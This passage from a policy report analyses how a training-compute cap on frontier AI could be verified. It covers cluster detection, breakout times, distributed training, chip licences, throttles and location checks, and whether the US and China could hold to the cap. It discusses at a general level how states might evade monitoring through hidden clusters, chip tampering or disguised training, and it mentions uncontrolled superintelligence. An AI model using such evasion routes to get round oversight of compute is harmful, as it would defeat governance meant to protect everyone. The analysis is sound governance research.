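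Smaller clusters are harder to find because they look more like ordinary commercial buildings and there are many more places to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. Electricity records have the same limitation, since a load of 0.1 megawatts doesn't stand out. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency miners can have one too.

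Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the practical limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, below which detection becomes much less reliable. They admit that this estimate rests on a single study of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, so the figure is not a firm lower limit.

Their figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. They say inspectors could not rule out a determined government having a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest a rough upper bound of a million, because Epoch AI could probably trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner with more work. A million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month, so that bound is not very reassuring. Power demand is a better reason for confidence, because a site of that size would draw about 1,000 megawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the needs of a mid-sized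 city such as San Diego, and would be very hard to conceal.

Scher and colleagues give similar limits. They think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult. However, they rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about these sources, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records, but neither group has tested its view.

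A government searching its own territory has the best chance of finding undeclared clusters, because it can order companies to report their chips, interview technicians and prosecute anyone who lies. Foreign inspectors depend on how much the host lets them see. Barnett warns that military data centres could cause particular trouble, because a state might refuse to open them to a rival even if they contained nothing illegal, and the rival could not tell whether the refusal hid a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's searches, which may be the hardest part for those two countries.

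### Breakout time

How small a cluster inspectors need to find depends on the cap. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks the cap needs to train a prohibited model. If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, then for a cluster of N chips and a run of C operations:

breakout time = C ÷ (N × 0.4 × 10^15) seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, to perform 10^27 FLOP. The same cluster would need about a month for 10^25 FLOP and three days for 10^24.

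| H100s in the cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Suppose governments want to find any cluster that could break the cap within a year. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, they would have to find clusters of about 79,000 H100s, which satellites can easily detect. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find clusters of about 79 H100s, which nobody claims to be able to do reliably from outside a country. If they could detect only clusters of 10,000 chips or more, the lowest cap they could enforce would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If a government could hide 100,000 chips, the lowest enforceable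 cap would be about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a hidden cluster could break even Aguirre's limit within a year.

Aguirre's cap is the easiest to verify, but companies have already built highly capable agents with less compute than it allows. MIRI's cap would restrain developers much more, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to find clusters about a thousand times smaller.

The table also somewhat overstates how long a violator would need. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator would use 8-bit numbers and run the chips at 50 per cent of peak speed, which divides every time in the table by about two and a half. On that basis, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider slow enough to leave such clusters unmonitored.

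Better methods would shorten the longest training times even more. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. A cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in under 11 months instead of eight years.

MIRI's slower timetable for registering clusters seems to follow from this kind of arithmetic. By its figures, a cluster of 100 H100s needs 117 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the plan is to find all clusters above that size by day 100. A cluster of 16 needs two years, which is how long the plan allows for finding it. But each deadline suits only the smallest clusters in its group. A cluster of 900 could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days, and if its owner failed to report it, inspectors might not find it until day 100.

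The register would also be too slow on its own. In the 90 days between updates, 10,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^25 FLOP, so MIRI would have inspectors monitor declared facilities continuously.

A government that openly abandoned the agreement would not need a hidden cluster, because it could use the data centres it had already declared. Colossus 2 alone could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. Putting chips in known places makes it easier for other countries to see such a breach and, in the worst case, disable the site, but it doesn't lengthen the breakout time.

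To lengthen it, governments would have to limit the number of chips. MIRI's draft would let the United States and China cap annual production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. A more drastic option is to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer monitoring because destroying the chips would take away the benefits of AI systems people already use.

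### Training spread over many sites

All these calculations treat a cluster as chips in one place. Developers have traditionally trained large models that way because the chips must exchange a lot of data. Researchers are working on distributed training, in which many separate sites contribute to one model over ordinary long-distance connections. If this worked well enough at large scale, a rule based on cluster size would be much weaker, since each site could be small enough to escape monitoring while their combined compute exceeded the cap. Satellites would also be less useful, because there might be no large building to find.

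MIRI's draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they are networked to work together. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, since training a large model takes a lot of memory. The draft would also ban research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities, to keep those methods from improving.

Barnett considers several further responses. Governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but they would then have to track many more owners. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for traffic patterns that suggest distributed training, though he thinks a capable adversary might defeat this. Intelligence agencies could search for the people and organisations involved.

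The limit on memory is the least intrusive of these measures, because officials could apply it when someone bought the chips. The others would extend surveillance from a few thousand large buildings to small businesses, universities and internet traffic. A higher cap would make the other measures less urgent, because a distributed run would need many more sites to exceed it.

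## Licences and limits built into chips

Even when inspectors know where a chip is, its owner could still use it for a prohibited run. An early treaty would rely mostly on law and people to prevent this. Developers would apply for permission, and inspectors in the data centre would check what the machines were doing. Advocates of caps hope to replace much of this work later with chips that run only for as long as a regulator allows. Some of the necessary parts are already in chips on sale today, but nobody has combined them into a working system.

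### One application under MIRI's draft

Suppose a hospital group wants to train a medical model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about nine days. That is below the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but above the 10^22 at which developers need permission. Before training began, the group's government would have to report the run to the treaty's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP.

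The body's staff could examine the data at the training site or over an approved secure connection. The government would supervise them, log what they looked at and guard against copying, which matters a great deal if the data include patients' records. If the staff could not see enough of the data, they could refuse the run for that reason alone.

American and Chinese inspectors would then go to the data centre and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to give written approval. Either side could refuse or ask for changes, and the article on training includes no deadline for a decision. The inspectors could not remove any data or storage devices.

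During training, the group could make small changes that the technical body had approved in advance, as long as it reported each one. The body could ask for copies of the half-trained and finished models. If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause the run, or every run of the same kind. It could also create a category for medical models, which it would normally approve.

This procedure does much to ease the fear that a rival is cheating with an approved project, because each of the two leading powers can inspect and veto the other's projects. Either could also hold up a harmless project for commercial or political reasons. Chinese and American inspectors would read code from each other's companies. The approved list limits what they could learn, since a legal run contains no new methods, but the training data might still be valuable.

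### Licences based on safety cases

Aguirre wants regulators to judge a system's danger from the developer's safety case instead of checking its methods against a list. He wants the guarantees in a safety case to give the probability that something will go wrong and a reason to believe the figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way when they calculate the average time between failures. Mathematical proof could supply some of these guarantees for AI, but Aguirre says people can currently prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

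MIRI's inspectors would have an easier job, because they could compare code with a list instead of predicting what the finished model would do. Aguirre's regulators could approve a new, safer method that MIRI's list would exclude, but they would be national officials, so a rival state would have to trust their judgement.

Under both systems, the developer describes a planned run, and somebody has to check that the chips perform that run and no other.

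### Checking the work on site

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rated dozens of possible measures by how ready they were. It gave data-centre inspections and continuous monitoring its highest rating, meaning that no technical obstacle prevented their use. Monitoring through the chips themselves got the lowest rating because it had no working prototypes.

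Other industries already accept constant inspection. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. In a data centre, inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic. If these checks left too much doubt, MIRI's draft would require the operator to switch the chips off.

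The draft leaves inference largely unrestricted, so much of the difficulty is in distinguishing it from training. Chips that train a model together normally exchange far more data than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between machines, which would make large-scale training impractical but leave inference largely unaffected.

That method is becoming less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one such project, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model spends much of its training generating attempts, which is inference.

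Software can also classify a cluster's work from its power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites programs that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, a data centre that ran 10,000 permitted inference jobs could produce about 500 false alarms. The accuracy figure also comes from tests where operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against operators who disguise their work.

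A more exact check is to repeat some of the declared work. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and record a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. Inspectors would later compare the logs from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the training run. Using a related method by Jia and colleagues, they could start from one snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and see whether they arrived at the next snapshot.

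Inspectors could check a run by repeating only part of it. If a developer divided a run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 20 of them, inspectors who reran 100 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one false stretch, using a tenth of the original computation. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false stretch, which is optimistic because inspectors have to allow for slight differences in rounding between machines.

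To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggested doing the reruns on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. He considered zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but they took too much computation at this scale. He left designing an efficient, provably secure protocol to future work. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the idea as needing research and development.

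### A licence, a meter and a throttle

Inspectors are expensive, and governments dislike having a rival's officials in their data centres. A chip that enforced the rules itself would reduce the need for inspectors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system made up of a licence, a meter and a throttle.

The licence is a short digital message that permits a stated amount of work. A regulator signs it with a private key, a number that only the regulator holds. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can change. The public key can't create signatures, so the chip's owner can't forge a licence.

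Each licence also carries its own serial number and the identity number of one chip. A chip rejects any licence made out to another chip, which stops an owner from copying one licence to other machines. It also rejects any licence whose serial number isn't higher than the last one it accepted, so nobody can use the same licence twice.

The meter measures how much of the licence the chip has used. It could count arithmetic operations, energy, data moved to and from memory, or hours of use. James Petrie, who has published a detailed design, prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. They are simple to count, and a chip can do only a limited number of operations in each one. O'Gara and colleagues note that using several meters together would make cheating harder.

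When the licence runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip. In one design from the research organisation RAND, the chip then runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would be enough to enforce Aguirre's cap, but not MIRI's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 1 per cent does as much work as 1,000 at full speed, so it could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. To enforce a low cap, the throttle would have to stop unlicensed chips in large clusters completely.

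Gentler throttles might be useful for slowing an AI system while people investigate it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and restricted its access to its own memory. Making one part of the memory slower to respond cut the speed at which a model writes tokens by 80 per cent but hardly affected how fast it reads a prompt. Shrinking the same part slowed prompt reading but hardly affected token writing. The changes would need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number for such a chip, but manufacturers would have to build them into new chips.

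### Renewing a licence in small steps

Aguirre suggests licensing computation in small amounts, so that a regulator can end a run by not renewing the licence. In the hospital group's project, for example, each of the 1,000 chips performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day at 40 per cent of full speed. If each licence covered that amount, every chip would need nine licences to finish the run.

Each day the data centre would send in signed meter readings and receive the next 1,000 licences. Suppose that on the fourth day inspectors found a technique that was not on the approved list. The technical body would stop issuing licences, and every chip would stop within a day. The most the group could do in the meantime is:

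unapproved work = number of chips × size of one licence

For this cluster, that is 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ninth of the planned run. But 100,000 chips with one-day licences could do 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP before they stopped, more than three times MIRI's cap. To keep the unapproved work below 10^22 FLOP, the regulator would have to renew each chip's licence about every four minutes. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, daily renewal would be enough, because the unapproved work could reach only about a third of 1 per cent of the cap.

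Frequent renewal makes a data centre depend on its connection to the regulator. *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 design for governing AI agents, avoids this by having the authority issue signed budgets at long intervals. Each budget has an expiry date, and the hardware enforces it without contacting anyone. A network failure therefore does no harm, but the authority has to wait longer for a withdrawal of permission to take effect.

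However well the meter is engineered, a count of operations doesn't show which model they were used for, so an owner could obtain small licences for inference and use them for a prohibited training run. To enforce a training cap, regulators would also have to limit how many chips can work together or get reliable evidence of what the chips computed.

### Limits on connections between chips

Aguirre proposes giving each chip a list of the other chips it could connect to. O'Gara and colleagues describe two similar approaches. A manufacturer could assemble a fixed group, called a pod, whose chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Alternatively, each chip could check its neighbours' identities and refuse to connect to more than a set number, which a regulator could later change.

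A lower cap requires smaller pods. A pod of 10,000 H100s would take years to reach Aguirre's limit but only days to reach MIRI's. Enforcing MIRI's cap would require pods of fewer than 100 chips, and dividing every large data centre into pods that small would disrupt many legitimate uses.

Chips in large clusters also fail regularly, and a fixed pod needs a secure way to admit replacements. The weakest point may be that a handful of altered chips could secretly pass training updates between pods, whereas someone cheating on metered licences has to defeat the mechanism on every chip. Ansari rates connection limits inside chips as speculative, although operators could soon limit clusters with ordinary network equipment. Both kinds of limit become less effective as developers learn to train over slow connections.

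### Locating a chip by signal delay

A regulator can check a chip's location by sending it a random message and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is no farther away than:

distance = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the division by two accounts for the round trip. Aguirre leaves out the division, which is safe but makes the possible area larger than necessary.

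Suppose a company says its chip is in Singapore, and the chip responds to a server there in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to respond. With several servers, a regulator can draw a circle around each one to mark how far away the chip could be, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

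A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and gets delayed. A chip in Singapore might also take 17 milliseconds to reply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a prohibited location whenever they can't rule it out, but this would cause trouble for honest owners with poor connections. An owner who managed to copy a chip's private key could also have a different machine reply from the approved location.

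Location checks are closer to use than the other chip-based methods. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown's CSET, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen conclude more cautiously that timed signals would produce useful leads on smugglers at a manageable but significant cost, and that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. They propose that an independent body run the servers and send people to investigate suspicious results.

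Location checks help enforce a cap mainly by keeping the register of chips accurate. They don't show what a chip in the right place is being used for.

### Signed records of training

A chip could also use its private key to sign a record of what it did. Aguirre calls this attested training, in which the developer receives cryptographic proof that a run used particular code and data and a certain amount of compute. A regulator could check the proof without seeing the model. This would close the gap in metering by connecting the operations to one training run.

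The H100 already has some of what this requires. Nvidia builds secret keys into each chip, and a protected mode lets a customer confirm that the chip is running approved software. Cloud companies use such features to reassure customers who share machines. But according to Ansari, the protected mode did not yet cover work spread across many chips, and the largest models train on thousands. A record from one chip also does not show whether other chips contributed to the run, so inspectors would need the connection limits or a complete list of the chips in the cluster.

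Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, which would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. The second processor would monitor every instruction and all data going in or out, count operations without double-counting, and enforce whatever rules the relevant governments had agreed. The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

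### What exists and what needs new chips

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of his plan. He expects software updates to meet many of the early requirements and new chips to provide lasting security. By contrast, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that licensing and location checks do not exist on current hardware, and that manufacturers can't add them later to chips without suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls a device.

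These accounts are easier to reconcile when the parts are listed separately.

| Mechanism | Available now | Tests and designs | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Intel processors with features that customers pay to unlock | Circuit design by Petrie | AI chips that require a licence to run |
| Meter | Performance counters in the H100 | Several published designs | A counter the owner can't alter |
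| Throttle | Control of clock speed | Simulation by Ma and Forzani | New circuits and a secure trigger |
| Connection limits | Restrictions in network equipment | Fixed pods and adjustable limits on paper | Chips that enforce the limit |
| Location check | Secure keys in the H100 | Demonstration on H100s | A worldwide set of trusted servers |
| Signed record | Signed reports from single H100s | Research on training logs | Records that cover a whole cluster |

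The H100 already has counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, not as a safeguard, and software can access them. They would be adequate if a cooperative company were reporting to its own government, but not if a state wanted to deceive a rival. Al Ramiah and colleagues include hardware limits in their plan for a pause, but concede that such mechanisms are not yet ready for use.

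Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If companies had started in 2026, the system would have been ready between 2032 and 2034. Size is no obstacle, because Petrie's off-switch would add only about half a per cent to the number of transistors in an H100.

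Scher and colleagues think the second stage could be much shorter. They suggest that technicians could adapt old chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips. They expect it to take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat without being caught. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since Aarne and colleagues made their estimates the year before.

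Owners of existing chips can also decline to install an update, so MIRI would begin by putting chips in declared buildings, where inspectors can insist on the update or watch the chips directly. Old chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, but until then, remote controls alone could not enforce a cap.

Tampering remains an unsolved problem for all of these designs, because the owner physically possesses the chip and a government can afford an excellent laboratory to study it. Ansari argues that any attempt to tamper with a chip should leave evidence an inspector can find, which is a more modest aim than building a chip nobody can break into.

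### Who would control the licences

Whoever holds the key that signs licences can decide whose computers work. Most companies that design AI chips are American, so Americans might hold the key by default. Ansari expects many countries to find that unacceptable, and considers the political objection to remote shutdown harder to answer than the technical one. An established AI company might persuade officials to refuse licences to its competitors, and an authoritarian government could refuse them to its critics.

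Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The objection is about security as well as politics, because a thief who stole the signing key could issue illegal licences, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down computers in hospitals and banks. Chinese officials are also suspicious of backdoors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market.

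The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the American bill on chip tracking, replies that nobody could interpret the bill as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't help the case for licences that expire, which are the kind of mechanism the bill avoids. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would have a year to study other methods, including ways to verify what a chip is computing, and could later require some of them, though presumably still not kill switches or geofencing.

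Aguirre proposes to address the problem of central control by dividing authority over licences among several governments. A chip could require signatures from N of M governments before it accepted a licence, so no single government could authorise a prohibited run. Blocking a licence would take M − N + 1 governments. For example, if three of five governments had to sign, three would have to refuse in order to block a run.

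If only the United States and China shared approval, requiring both signatures would let either country shut down the other's AI data centres by refusing to sign, while requiring just one would let either approve its own violations. A larger group would offer a better balance, but the two would have to let other countries outvote them. Petrie and colleagues have also proposed shared approval, but Ansari found no prototype and rated the idea speculative. Designers of such a system would still have to decide what a chip should do when a government fails to answer.

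For chips that are already running, MIRI's draft would allow a remote off switch, but only if the United States and China both agree to use it. This protects each of them from a hostile shutdown, but either could also veto the shutdown of its own illegal project, so the switch would work only against other countries. An expiring licence has the reverse effect, because chips stop unless both governments keep renewing it.

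Longer licences could make this choice easier. If each lasted a month, a government that lost its rival's approval would have a month to negotiate or find another solution. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in that time. Aguirre's cap would allow that, but it is a hundred times MIRI's cap. To enforce a low cap with chips alone, the two governments would have to accept licences so short that either could halt the other's AI systems within minutes.

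Privacy is easier to protect than independence. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Privacy still conflicts somewhat with verification, because under Aguirre's proposal a regulator would see only total computation and could not tell a medical model from a prohibited one. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, so governments would have to decide how much of each to give up before engineers could finish the design.

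## Whether a cap would bind rivals

A cap would fail if the United States or China preferred to break it, even if it were well chosen and inspectors could enforce it on companies. How hard it would be to hold the two governments to it depends mainly on what each expects the winner of an AI race to gain. A government has a reason to cheat if it expects to control the AI it builds. If it expects to lose control, it mainly needs to know that its rival has stopped too. In late 2026, the American government, at least, still wanted to win the race.

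### What two rivals stand to gain

Suppose two equally matched governments must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. On an invented scale, winning with the AI under control is worth 100, mutual restraint 60, losing to a rival that controls its AI 10, and a superintelligence that nobody controls 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one government's average score, depending on how likely it thinks the builder is to keep control.

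| Chance of control | This government's choice | Score if the rival holds back | Score if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Hold back | 60 | 9 |
| 90% | Race | 90 | 50 |
| 10% | Hold back | 60 | 1 |
| 10% | Race | 10 | 6 |

If both governments put the chance of control at 90 per cent, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score 50, although each would have scored 60 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise won't solve it, because each side gains 30 points by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points, or 60 if inspectors caught only half of all cheats.

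At 10 per cent, each government does best by copying the other. Racing alone would probably end in disaster, but if the rival races anyway, a small chance of winning is better than none. This is an assurance problem, in which neither side wants to cheat but each needs some confidence that the other won't. On these scores, a government would hold back if it thought there was at least an 8 per cent chance that its rival would too.

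Verification matters most between these extremes. A government that saw a 50 per cent chance of control would hold back only if it was about 69 per cent sure that its rival would too. Above a 60 per cent chance, it would not hold back even if it were certain of its rival, because it would rather win than see everyone stop. Different scores would move these thresholds, but whether a cap needed penalties or only inspections would still depend on how confident governments were of control.

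### The belief Aguirre relies on

Aguirre relies on governments becoming pessimistic about controlling such AI. He hopes they will see that they are in a "suicide race", as he thinks the United States and the Soviet Union did near the end of the Cold War. Both came to accept that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker because of the resulting nuclear winter, and large arms reductions followed.

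In some ways the case for restraint should be stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its builder along with everybody else. But this will affect leaders' choices only if they believe it. Leaders had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nothing comparable has happened with AI. Scher also grants that people don't yet universally regard AI as dangerous, as they do nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

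Another of Aguirre's arguments could persuade governments that do expect to keep control. He sees four ways for a race to end: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks a winner would have to disarm its rivals, and that nuclear-armed rivals that expected this would try to steal or destroy the system first. On the scores above, a government that was 90 per cent confident of control would still prefer mutual restraint if it thought racing alone had more than a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophic war.

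That makes restraint attractive not only to pessimists. But it assumes that rivals would recognise the danger in time and would risk a war over it. If AI improved gradually, or a government hid its best system, there might be no obvious moment to attack.

There is little evidence that the American government holds either belief. Aguirre himself cites a recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that the United States fund a project like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump said in September 2026 he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (*Trump,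 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

China's position is less clear. President Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but a government could sincerely want that and still hope to control it itself. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### Pausing first or agreeing first

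Aguirre would have the United States pause first and threaten to resume if others refused to follow. Scher and colleagues would start with a joint agreement, because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate is close to Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

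The six-month figure applies only if American developers stop completely. Aguirre's proposed pause would stop only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, so companies could keep improving their models with smaller runs and would lose little of their lead at first. They would lose more if Chinese developers began training much larger models, but the United States could then resume its own larger runs.

How well the threat to resume would work depends on what Chinese leaders expect. If they think they would lose an unrestricted race, they have a good reason to join. If they think they can catch up during the pause, they would do better to prolong the negotiations without agreeing to anything. A deadline would limit what they could gain by stalling, but only if American officials were willing to enforce it.

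A joint agreement avoids that problem, but developers would continue racing during the negotiations. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might also stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored capacity after it began. A long, public negotiation would give them time to do so.

Governments could combine the two approaches. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and other confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions in stages, as past arms-control agreements did. A short American pause at a high cap could be an early stage, and would show whether China was willing to reciprocate.

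### Countries that stay out

An agreement between the United States and China would not hold AI back for long if developers elsewhere kept advancing it, so both plans offer other countries benefits for joining and withhold benefits if they refuse.

Aguirre would give members technical support and restrict other countries' access to the best chips. Scher and colleagues would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If one of them came close to building superintelligence, members could disrupt the project by other means. Scher has listed destroying infrastructure as an option.

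The closest precedent for this bargain is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons but kept the right to use nuclear power. MIRI's draft could make a similar offer, since it would let people keep using existing AI. Scher also mentions the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but restraint would cost much more with AI. He puts annual sales of those chemicals at around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is very large.

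Pressure of this kind could work against a small country that imports its chips. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few holdout states, unless they already had a lot of untracked hardware. Such pressure is much less likely to work against a great power. Aguirre concedes that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. The United States and China could probably impose a cap on most other countries, but they would have to agree to it themselves.

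### What American export controls have done to China

American restrictions on chip exports partly test whether limiting a rival's compute keeps it behind. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, with a licence, was the H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. According to AsiaOne, he said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

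Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies held, and the Chinese share had been falling. The figure excludes smuggled chips, and adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for these would raise China's share to about 9 per cent. TIME identifies chips as the bottleneck for Chinese AI, since China has plenty of electricity.

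There is a similar gap between individual companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Yet Chinese models have stayed only months behind. Epoch AI found that they trailed the frontier by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, and that American developers made every frontier model in the period it studied. It also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

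Other comparisons suggest an even smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index, but a difference in scores doesn't show how long the gap would take to close.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot had published its own results for these tests, so they may favour K3, but Fable 5 still did at least as well on most of them.

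By a rough calculation, some Chinese developers have done better than their hardware alone would suggest. If each year the largest training runs grow fivefold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, leading developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A seven-month lag is then equivalent to having about a fifth as much compute, but some Chinese developers have less than a tenth as much as their American competitors. The comparison is loose because company spending also covers inference.

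Copying probably explains part of this. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models and learn from published research. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI. Hiring skilled researchers could help too.

### Why a cap on everyone would work differently

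Export controls hold back one country while its rival continues, so the restricted country always has a stronger foreign model to copy. If a cap stopped everyone else, a violator could still copy any existing models that were better than its own, but it would have to make each further advance itself. It would probably progress more slowly than Chinese companies have under export controls.

Export controls also limit how many chips a country has, while a training cap limits how anyone may use them. China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips, although its share of the world's total is small. If all of them could work together at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform 10^27 FLOP, the limit under Aguirre's cap, in about 16 days. A chip shortage therefore can't keep China below even that cap without the Chinese government's cooperation.

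The controls may even make that cooperation harder to get. They give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which inspectors would then have to monitor. To join a chip accounting system, China would also have to disclose its hardware, including smuggled chips, to a government trying to limit how much it has. The United States could offer to relax the controls in return, but the extra chips would let China train a prohibited model sooner if the agreement collapsed.

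### A sudden jump when the cap ends

Critics of caps worry that companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods while a cap was in force, then use everything at once when it ended. AI might then improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would have over several years, leaving little time to adapt.

A fixed compute cap would leave less progress unused than this suggests, because developers could apply better methods immediately in permitted models. But they couldn't use the extra hardware in a single training run. Colossus 2 could already exceed Aguirre's cap many times over in a year, and companies would probably continue to build such sites to run AI for customers.

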